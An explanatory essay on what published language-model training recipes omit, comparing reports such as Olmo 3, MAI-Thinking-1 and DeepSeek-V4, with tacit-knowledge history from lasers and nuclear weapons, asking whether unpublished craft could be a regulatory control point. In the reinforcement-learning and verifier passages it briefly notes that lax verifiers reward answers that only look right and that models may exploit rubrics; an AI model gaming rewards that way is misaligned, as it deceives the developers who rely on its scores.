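# What published AI training recipes leave out: tacit knowledge, data quality and infrastructure

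## How a language model is trained, and what a published recipe contains

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts well and, in the later stages, until it does what people ask. A *training recipe* is the full set of choices that turns data and computing power into a trained model, including which text to use and in what proportions, how large to make the model, how fast to adjust its parameters, and what to reward. Developers publish parts of their recipes in papers and technical reports. The *unpublished craft* is everything else someone would need to carry out a recipe well. Some proposals for limiting AI depend on how much that craft matters, because no one can control methods already in print.

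Many companies let anyone download their trained models. Most of these *open-weight* releases come without the training data or the complete recipe (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). The Allen Institute for AI made an exception with its Olmo 3 family of models, also releasing the data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is therefore a good guide to what the stages of training involve.

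### Collecting and filtering data

The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that were too short or repetitive, leaving 38.8 billion. The team then removed exact copies, near copies and recurring passages such as page headers, which left 9.7 billion. A small program sorted these into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. With 20 grades of quality for each topic, the team had 480 groups of text to draw from.

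The team defined "quality" through the examples it picked to train the scoring program, with chat transcripts and plain-language explanations as good text and a sample of web pages as bad. With different examples, the filter would have kept different pages. Authors can truthfully write that they applied a quality filter without disclosing the examples or the cut-off score.

The next decision is the *data mixture*, the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and so on. Olmo 3's main mixture was about 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% code, with mathematical pages making up most of the rest. To find good proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicted test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. It also repeated the better pages. In the team's illustration of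 the method, the worst 40% of pages on a topic are removed and the best 5% appear seven times. Other developers publish much less. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives shares by broad category but doesn't name the datasets.

### Pretraining

During pretraining the model works through the mixture and predicts the next *token*, a word or a fragment of one, over and over. After each batch of text an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly toward better predictions. Most of the *compute* goes into this stage. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long practical guide from a company that builds and hosts open models, gives the usual approximation:

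*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining.

Developers have to set the *learning rate*, which governs how far each adjustment moves the parameters. A rate that is too high can make training break down, and one that is too low wastes compute. The right value depends on other settings. Ettinger and colleagues used a peak rate twice as high for the larger Olmo 3 model as for the smaller one. They call this unintuitive, though larger batches partly made up for it. When the model's error suddenly jumps mid-run, developers also have to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy, or change a setting, and a report on the finished model can leave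 all of that out.

Developers can't afford to test every choice at full size, so they run *ablations*, experiments that change or remove one ingredient to see what it contributes, and *scaling ladders*, series of increasingly large trial runs that help predict whether a choice will still help in the final model. They need these tests even when they have published advice to follow. Hugging Face started its ablations for one model with 25% code in the training mixture, as an earlier paper recommended, but scores on English tests fell and it settled on 10%. A recipe can state the final figure in one line, but recording which other figures fail, and how badly, takes more room, and that knowledge often stays in the developer's notes.

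### Mid-training

Mid-training is a shorter stage that concentrates on mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked examples of reasoning. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens per run, compared with nearly six trillion in the main pretraining mixture. The team first tested candidate datasets in small trials. In the standard version, it continued training a model on five billion tokens of the candidate and five billion of web text, then compared the result with a model given ten billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, it ran 80 such trials on 25 sources and kept five. A paper could list those five without mentioning the other twenty. The omission would matter little to a reader building a similar model, but more to one whose model is different enough that the ranking might change.

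In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA describe this stage for models meant to work as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. They had to choose how much of the original pretraining data to replay so that the model would not lose older abilities, and settled on 20%. They also had to decide whether to train the model to predict the text that tools return, and decided against it because it hurt later results. They remark that technical reports rarely explain how developers build, filter and weight the data for mid-training.

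### Supervised fine-tuning

At this point, a model can continue text well but doesn't reliably answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on requests paired with good responses. To get those responses, a developer can pay specialists through an *expert data vendor*, a company that hires people to write, grade or design training material. It can also use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. The Olmo 3 team collected requests from open datasets, filtered them heavily and had existing models write out the reasoning.

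A paper can omit who wrote the responses, what instructions the writers had, how many responses the developer rejected, and when to stop fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues note that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, so the harm may not appear until the next stage. Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, add another step in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

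### Reinforcement learning with verifiers

In the last stage, the model practises by attempting a problem several times. A *verifier*, which can be a program, a written rubric or another model, scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the simplest kind, a program that checks mathematical answers against known solutions and runs code through a set of tests, giving a reward only if the code passes them all. A *reinforcement learning environment* combines a verifier with a simulated setting for the task, such as a software project with a fault to repair.

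The developer decides which tasks to include, how hard they should be, and how strict the verifier is. A model learns little from problems that it always or never solves, and a lax verifier rewards answers that only look right. The developer also sets the number of attempts at each problem and their maximum length. The training run in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used 16 attempts per problem and raised the limit on their length from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens during the run. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of these later stages is less developed than that of pretraining, so they had to find good settings by repeated experiment.

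### Four reasons why something is missing

Readers can't tell from a gap in a report why the information is missing, but the reason matters a good deal to anyone who wants to supply that information or keep others from getting it.

A developer may withhold a detail as a trade secret. A rival can hire someone who knows it, steal it, or run experiments until it finds something equally good. The developer can protect the secret with contracts and computer security, and a government could strengthen those protections.

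Developers buy other ingredients from outside vendors under contract. If a company has paid doctors to write ten thousand medical problems, it may have no right to publish them, or may not want to give away what it paid for. A competitor with enough money can buy such data without learning any secret, provided a vendor is willing to sell, and if the first vendor has promised exclusivity it can try another. Any attempt to restrict access to such data would have to cover vendors as well as developers.

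Published reports leave out a great deal because their authors thought it too dull to print. Hugging Face writes in its guide that these reports "only show what worked" and omit the late-night debugging. Tunstall, one of the guide's authors, goes further in the abstract for a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, writing that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an Interconnects essay, makes a similar point about data work, which it describes as unglamorous but often the most impactful kind of work. Nobody keeps this material secret for its own sake. A newcomer can learn it by asking, reading released code, or making the same mistakes and fixing them, and a single candid guide can put years of it into print.

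Finally, some know-how is missing because nobody has put it into words. An experienced engineer may look at a chart of a model's errors and feel that the training run will recover, without being able to explain why. People learn this by working with someone who has the skill or by training many models themselves. Staff take it with them when they change jobs, and a ban on publishing does not prevent that.

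The reasons for leaving something out overlap. Interconnects describes skill in managing "yolo runs", which are gambles on a large run without the usual careful testing, as coveted and closely held. The skill is partly a secret and partly judgement that the people who have it might struggle to explain even if they wanted to. The reasons also change over time, as when a tedious detail turns out to be valuable and a company stops talking about it.

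### Polanyi, Collins and tacit knowledge

Know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot easily write down, is usually called *tacit knowledge*. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, whose starting point was that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million others, though we usually cannot explain how.

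Polanyi's slogan doesn't specify whether tacit knowledge is impossible to put into words or just hasn't been explained yet. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how laboratories copied one another's lasers, tried to settle this by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins writes that one kind, *relational* tacit knowledge, is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a team training a model might always exclude tool outputs from the learning process but forget to mention it because everyone in the building does the same.

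*Somatic* tacit knowledge has to do with the human body and its limits, as in riding a bicycle or typing without looking at the keys. Polanyi could write down a formula for keeping a bicycle upright that no human rider can use, though a fast enough robot might. The nearest thing in model training is the engineer's feeling about the error chart, but the comparison is loose because reading a chart takes no physical skill. Although Collins counts the brain as part of the body, his clearest cases involve muscles and balance.

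*Collective* tacit knowledge depends on living in a society and sharing its judgements. In Collins's example, a machine could do much of a master baker's work but could not judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Deciding whether a chatbot's tone is tactful or condescending, and therefore which answers to reward, takes similar judgement. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can yet foresee how to spell out collective knowledge.

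Researchers who apply these terms to machine learning have had to change their meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built software that tries to recreate the code behind research papers, and sorted the details those papers omit by Collins's three kinds. They use "somatic" for whatever one learns by running the code and watching what happens, which no longer involves the body. They use "collective" for a field's shared conventions, such as standard ways of preparing data. Their software recovers these conventions by comparing many programs, so they are probably not collective in Collins's strict sense.

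An older list is in some ways closer to the four reasons above. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) lists five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists through personal contact. One of them, "concealed knowledge", includes both tricks that a scientist wants to hide and details that a journal had no room for. Collins reasonably finds this kind philosophically uninteresting, but it includes much of what interests a regulator. A regulator needs to separate the tricks from the details, because a company will fight to protect a trick but may give a dull detail to anyone who asks. The list also leaves out things that a laboratory buys.

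*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a further objection to Collins, that he confuses what a person knows with the task the person performs. It argues that his view makes a typist's skill less tacit because a machine can type. That does seem odd as an account of knowledge, but the task is what matters to anyone trying to control a technology. If an outsider can match an engineer's judgement with a monitoring program or a few hundred trial runs, the engineer's inability to explain that judgement does not protect the technology.

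### Whether the craft can serve as a control point

Some proposals would restrict AI to *tool AI*, meaning systems that do bounded tasks set by people and have little freedom to act on their own. To enforce such a limit, a government or a group of developers needs a *control point*, something scarce that capability depends on and that someone can withhold or regulate. Published methods can't serve as a control point, because no one can recall a paper once people all over the world have copies. If public information is enough to train a general agent, the restriction fails as soon as someone with enough compute decides to ignore it. The remaining question is whether the unpublished craft of training could serve as a control point.

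The answer depends partly on what the craft is needed for. It might explain the entire gap between the best model in the world and the tenth best, yet be unnecessary for building a competent general agent, which is what a tool-only rule has to prevent. A secret that holds rivals back for six months may also be very valuable to its owner but of little use to a regulator who needs the limit to last for decades. And if outsiders can rediscover the craft by running enough experiments, the compute for those experiments is the scarce resource, and a regulator would do better to control it directly.

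## Why unwritten know-how might hold back imitators

The craft can work as a control point only if people who have just the published description struggle to get the same result. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found a clear case of this among laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. It ran at ordinary air pressure, where an electric discharge through gas tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory had solved this problem by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. The laboratory kept the device secret for two years before announcing it in early 1970.

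### Copying a laser

By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins traced twelve links through which the know-how spread, four of which involved someone moving for a long period.

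Some of what people learned this way was simple once they had seen it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor raised on a metal frame, close to the electrode, and would have built a frame too.

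The experts did not fully understand their own lasers either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a team that tried to follow this advice found impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that talking to each other would have saved the laboratories perhaps six months and £2,000. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built a laser.

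Part of the difficulty was secrecy. University laboratories that saw each other as rivals would show a visitor only some of the apparatus, or answer questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". It is therefore hard to say how many failures came from what the experts couldn't explain and how many from what they chose not to share.

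Collins chose this case to illustrate an argument and admits it probably suited his purpose unusually well, because the field was new and nobody had learned the skills as a student. The barrier also didn't last long. A French laboratory and a British government laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Two Canadian companies were soon making the lasers, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

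Collins's later study of sapphire describes a much longer delay. A group in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once it starts, which matters to people who build gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years nobody in the West could match the result. A Glasgow group did so in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Moscow scientist. Collins blames missing know-how for only some of the delay, because Western scientists also had weak ties to Russian ones and could not rule out that the Russians were using special crystals. Once the Glasgow group had the technique, one of its members repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

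### Judgement in the design of nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists of technology MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designing nuclear weapons depends on skill passed from person to person, that skill could die out if people stopped designing them for long enough. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the technology, even with the old documents. In a version of the article published as a chapter in the essay collection *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that about two generations would be long enough.

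The two men interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers there simulated explosions with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but one said that even the most modern programs left out "major pieces of physics". Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Where the programs fell short, they relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. They reckoned that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty. Another had tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook and given up.

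Many of these witnesses had an interest in stressing judgement, because they opposed a prospective ban on nuclear tests on the ground that judgement needs tests to keep it sharp. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists. He concedes a more serious limitation, which is that most of the designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons in which a small error could ruin the result, while larger, simpler bombs tolerate more error.

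The history of simpler bombs, starting with the first, provides some evidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be easy.

Countries that built the bomb later had much better information and still found the work hard. The Soviet team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and the team's leader said that they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. People Britain had sent to Los Alamos during the war wrote a manual from memory, but the British project still took five years, and its engineers ended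 up filling gaps between blocks of explosive with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

Missing know-how does not explain all of those years. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and they differed in how much they spent and how urgently they worked. MacKenzie therefore declines to say how many months or years the lack of know-how adds.

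In one case, the difficulty of producing nuclear material was not a factor. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. It had access to Los Alamos's documents and to American stocks of nuclear material, but its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the bomb was still standing afterwards. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, attributes this to a lack of know-how. But the laboratory had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and had used an untried material, uranium hydride, so ambition may have contributed as much as inexperience.

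### Countries that managed without teachers

Most of these countries got their bomb, which weakens the case for relying on know-how as a barrier. The Soviet Union, France and China did so without much personal contact with anyone who had designed one before. MacKenzie acknowledges that the first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have worked.

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful countries relied almost entirely on their own scientists. Many had trained abroad, often in civilian nuclear laboratories, and came home with a good deal of relevant skill even though nobody had taught them to make a weapon. They could also work out what they hadn't been told. When Iranian engineers were building centrifuges to enrich uranium, many of the machines shook apart. The engineers eventually worked out that technicians were assembling the parts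 with bare hands, and that a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor. By then they had lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. Dennis concludes that a country without the know-how will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but that this is unlikely to stop a determined programme.

Latecomers also know that the task is possible. A physicist told Collins that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to start that nobody would persist without knowing that they work. Britain's 1952 nuclear test helped persuade the French that a country could build a bomb without being a superpower. The American government's published history disclosed in 1945 that both plutonium and uranium bombs were possible, so the Soviet team could safely concentrate on plutonium at first, whereas the Americans had pursued both at great expense.

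Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine. This is one of four ways Collins lists in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. In the others, people learn by watching and asking, science explains why a habit matters, and the skill spreads from person to person until it is common. Attempts to copy a result can also help reveal the skill involved. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and describe how the work makes them reflect on what counts as the same experiment.

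MacKenzie doubts that equipment removes the need for skill, and gives Iraq as an example. The country bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and useful software from abroad, but by 1991, after about fifteen years of work, it still had no bomb. A shortage of skilled people held it back. Skill wasn't the only obstacle, though, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled Iraq's reactor and left it with a harder way to get material for a bomb.

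He also concedes that a group content with a crude bomb might need much less skill. Every well-documented national programme since 1945 wanted its first bomb to lead to a more advanced arsenal, and nobody is known to have tried to build only a crude one, so nobody can be sure. A tool-only rule for AI has the same weakness, because it has to stop mediocre general agents as well as advanced ones.

American nuclear weapons laboratories have kept their skills alive without full nuclear tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, they have used smaller experiments and supercomputers to train a new generation, though senior managers still say they ultimately depend on expert judgement. AI developers train models all the time, so their skills do not fade. Know-how would disappear in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined only after a long and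 nearly universal halt in training.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Anyone can copy software exactly, unlike a laser or a bomb. Two weapons built to the same design are never quite alike, because batches of material vary and new workers do things differently. A copied training program is identical to the original, including any details whose importance its developers never noticed. If the TEA laser had been software, the length of the wire would have been in the file. The file won't necessarily explain why the developers chose a particular setting or what they would do if a run went wrong, and it may depend on data that the copier doesn't have. But it provides much of what Collins's physicists were missing.

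Model developers also find out quickly whether something works. Small trials like those in Olmo 3 produce test scores that a developer can compare. A developer can also record a model's error throughout training and go back to a saved copy. Nuclear weapons designers had few tests, and a nuclear explosion destroys any instrument close enough to measure it properly. Trial and error is therefore a much better substitute for a teacher in model development than in weapons design.

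Copying works less well for qualities that are hard to score. Collins could tell when a TEA laser was working because its beam could make a wall smoke. When he studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he found that the physicists disagreed about whether the detectors worked. A model's error in predicting text can be checked clearly, as the laser could. Whether a model gives wise advice is harder to judge, and a newcomer who can't tell good advice from bad won't know when the copying has succeeded.

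AI engineers can also move more freely than nuclear weapons designers, whom governments tried to stop from taking their skills to other countries. Engineers regularly change employers, which gives their new colleagues the kind of personal contact that worked for the laser builders. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted twenty experts on how AI companies' secrets might get out. The experts rated spying through human contacts as highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. They also worried about employees giving secrets away by accident, in a conference talk or a casual conversation.

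The cost of full-size training runs is the best reason to expect a lasting barrier. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Small trials can't reveal every problem that will appear at full size, so some judgement probably comes only from taking part in large runs, which few people get to do, much as weapons designers learned from nuclear tests. However, an organisation that can afford several large runs can develop this judgement itself, and hiring someone who has it will do little for an organisation that can't afford any. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent.

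### Judging a piece of know-how as a control point

RAND uses the term *algorithmic insight* for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding raw datasets and trained models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote their report to help companies protect such insights, and most of it describes levels of security. They also list six characteristics that affect how easily an insight can leak and how much a thief would want it. A regulator can use the same characteristics to judge whether an insight would make a good control point.

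The report contrasts a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain with a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The table applies the six characteristics to a one-line change in a training program and to a data pipeline (the software that collects, cleans and selects training text) that is also tens of thousands of lines long.

| Characteristic | One-line training trick | Large data pipeline |
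|---|---|---|
| Size: how much there is to learn or copy | One person can memorise it | A thief has to take files |
| Access: who needs it for their work | Anyone who works on the training code | Many engineers, though most need only one part |
| Medium: where it is kept | Code, notes, messages and memory | Mostly code, plus what its builders know about running it |
| Observability: whether outsiders can detect it | It usually leaves no obvious sign | Outsiders may notice better results but can't see the method |
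| Transferability: how easily it works elsewhere | Often easy to try on another model | Needs adapting to other data and computers |
| Shelf life: how long it remains valuable | Until a rival tries the same idea or finds a better one | Probably longer, because rebuilding it takes work |

A one-line trick is a very poor control point because its only real protection is secrecy, which ends as soon as someone mentions it. The trick might still be extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its attention mechanism is simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

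A company has a much better chance of protecting the pipeline. It can give each team access to only one part and watch for anyone copying large numbers of files. But preventing theft is of little use to a regulator if outsiders can manage without the company's pipeline. A competitor needs only a pipeline that produces text of similar quality, and the Allen Institute has already published the code and data behind Olmo 3. Similarly, the American laboratory with the banister rail didn't need the official electrodes to make its laser work.

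Shelf life comes closest of the six characteristics to covering this, because it includes how long it will take someone else to make the same discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years, but even years may be too short for a regulator.

Unwritten know-how is also difficult to use as a control point because every developer would have to need it, whatever kind of model they were building. Almost everyone in the field would then have reason to steal or rediscover it. Know-how that suits only one company's systems may not spread, but other developers can ignore it.

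The laser and bomb cases show that unwritten know-how can hold back imitators. Capable people with detailed documents failed until they had watched someone else succeed or had repeated much of the work themselves. But the delays ranged from probably a few weeks for the Iranian centrifuges to about twenty years for the sapphire measurements, so no one can estimate from them how long a competent AI developer would be delayed. That estimate requires evidence from AI development, starting with what developers publish and what they leave out.

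## What technical reports disclose and what they omit

Developers used to publish more about their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its main training settings and the share of each of five datasets in its training text. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, the company withheld the architecture (the model's internal design), the hardware, the amount of compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. This showed rivals that a scaling ladder (a series of smaller models used to predict a larger one's performance) could work at that size, but the report didn't explain how to build one.

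Since then, companies that sell access to closed models have mostly published *system cards*, which cover safety tests and behaviour much more than training. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (2025), for example, names broad kinds of training data but not their proportions. Many developers of open-weight models, especially in China, instead publish long engineering reports, and Microsoft has now published one too.

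### Three detailed reports compared

Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model that the company trained from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two open-weight models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The table compares both reports with the fully open Olmo 3.

| | Olmo 3 | *MAI-Thinking-1* | *DeepSeek-V4* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Complete, with code | Complete | Complete |
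| Data sources | The data itself | Broad kinds, but no full list of datasets or suppliers | Broad kinds |
| Mixture proportions | Yes | Shares of seven broad kinds | No |
| Filtering rules | Yes, with code | Methods and some cut-offs | A few general remarks |
| Training settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, for pretraining |
| Verifiers | Method and code | Over 20 pages on reinforcement learning | Method, but not the rubrics |
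| Infrastructure | Code and training logs | Long description | Long description |
| Failed experiments | Some | Some | Some |
| Total research cost | Enough to estimate the final run | Enough to estimate the final run | Enough to estimate the final run |

Microsoft and DeepSeek describe their architectures in enough detail for an engineer to rebuild them. Both use a *mixture of experts*, a network with many small parts, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Microsoft's has 78 layers, half of which contain 512 experts each, with eight active at a time. DeepSeek gives similar figures, along with the peak and final learning rates.

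The developer of an open-weight model gives up very little by disclosing its architecture, because anyone who downloads the model needs the architecture to run it. Companies also reuse each other's designs. Microsoft adopted the pattern of attention layers in Google's Gemma 3 and NVIDIA's way of compressing the data that goes to the experts. DeepSeek trained V4 with an algorithm called Muon, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already used a version of it for *Kimi K2* (2025).

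DeepSeek says much less about data, which it covers in two paragraphs. It gives a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers. It mentions removing web pages that were generated automatically in bulk, but not how it recognised them. For much of the remaining preparation, it refers readers to its report on the previous model. Its V4 model card divides the pretraining data into just two kinds, public and licensed.

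The treatment of verifiers is similar. When a program can't check an answer, DeepSeek has the model itself grade the answer against written rubrics, and trains it both to answer and to grade. DeepSeek says this needed only a "minimal set" of human annotations, but doesn't give a number or print the rubrics. Someone who copied the method would still have to write rubrics for every kind of task and find out which ones the model could exploit.

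Even a formula can leave out the numbers that make it work. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trains a single student model to imitate them all. In simplified notation, training minimises

*L* = Σ *wᵢ* × *D*(student, teacher *i*)

Here *D* measures how far the student's predictions differ from those of teacher *i* on text the student wrote, and *wᵢ* is that teacher's weight. DeepSeek says the weights usually depend on each specialist's importance, but doesn't give their values. A newcomer could find reasonable weights by experiment, though only after training the specialists.

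Other developers have reached a similar outline. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method to combine twelve specialists into a Korean model. Moonshot used nine for Kimi K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and Microsoft trained three for MAI-Thinking-1. Because so many developers have described this approach in print, keeping the outline secret would no longer protect anyone. The tasks the specialists practised on and the verifiers that scored their work are harder to copy from a report.

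*Kimi K3* (2026) shows that a developer can publish a good deal of engineering without releasing its training data. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model and software for running its attention layers, distributing work among its experts and providing environments where agents can practise. It described how it collected the training data but, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out, did not release the datasets, so nobody could reproduce the model from scratch.

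### Microsoft's account of its data

Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 looks like an exception to this pattern. The blogger finisky, in a post titled *MAI-Thinking-1*, calls its data section "remarkably thorough", and the section includes much that developers usually leave out. Of the 30 trillion tokens in pretraining, 55% were code, 16% science and engineering, 15% general web text and 5% mathematics, with books, other documents and multilingual text making up the rest. Microsoft also says how often it repeated each kind. It trained the model on the mathematical text about five times on average, but on only 6% of the available multilingual text that didn't fit into another category.

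Olmo 3's mixture, by contrast, was mostly web pages, with much less code. The categories don't match exactly, because Microsoft counts a web page about physics as science, but the teams made very different choices. A reader with both sets of figures still doesn't know which to use, because the best proportions depend on what the model is for and how much good text of each kind the developer has.

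The methods are probably more useful to an outsider than the proportions. Like the Olmo 3 team, Microsoft removes exact and near copies. It also looks for pages that a website has produced from one template, such as thousands of calculator pages that differ only in their numbers. Then it looks for documents that different people wrote independently but that have essentially the same content, such as students' answers to a standard programming exercise. It finds these with a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which anyone can use. For Wikipedia, Microsoft found that training on the raw page markup worked better than training on cleaned text, even though the markup is about three times as long.

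Some of the training settings would also be hard to guess. Developers commonly lower the learning rate to about a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Microsoft stopped at a tenth because the model then did better after reinforcement learning. A team that judged the setting by the model's scores at the end of pretraining might never notice the benefit. This resembles the raised capacitor in the TEA laser, which was easy to copy once someone had seen it, but Microsoft published its setting.

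Microsoft has not released the data. It also withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers, citing "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Its contracts with data suppliers include confidentiality terms, so it may not be free to name some of them, and it may prefer to keep others from rivals. Outsiders cannot tell which reasons apply to which datasets.

A less obvious gap concerns the tests that Microsoft used to choose its mixture. It measured how well each trial model predicted the text in nearly 40 private collections, and combined the results like this:

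score = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

Anyone can copy those weights, but the collections include Microsoft's private code, conversations from internal testing of earlier models, and worked solutions to advanced problems that Microsoft commissioned from vendors. The published mixture did best on those tests, and an outsider can't run them to see whether a different mixture would suit different data.

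This gap may not be very hard to fill. Microsoft explains that tests of this kind are much easier to build than question-and-answer tests, because a developer can start with any relevant text the model hasn't seen and improve the collection gradually. A rival could make its own tests without Microsoft's permission, though they would be different and perhaps worse.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

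The developers in the table chose to write at length, so they make the industry look more open than it is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored a wider group of 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds its main model, what it discloses about the model itself, and how it handles the model's use. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

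The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were especially secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Neither shares any information about the data used to build its models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

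The 18-point drop in the average score probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies have become. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The low scores on data are better evidence of what companies omit than the drop in the average, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Microsoft also left information about data out of much longer reports.

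The index was also not designed to measure whether an outsider could copy a model. Companies earn points for disclosing risks and environmental effects, which would not help anyone copy a model. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, though its models are not among the strongest. A company can therefore score well without disclosing anything that the leading developers lack, or score badly despite publishing an architecture that its rivals adopt.

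### Why a gap may not matter

Sometimes a developer omits a detail only because it hasn't published it yet, so an omission doesn't show that the missing detail made the model good. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted at the time that Moonshot had not disclosed how many parameters were active for each token or how it had trained the model. An audit done then would have recorded both as secrets, but within about two weeks Moonshot's technical report provided the active parameter count and much of the training method.

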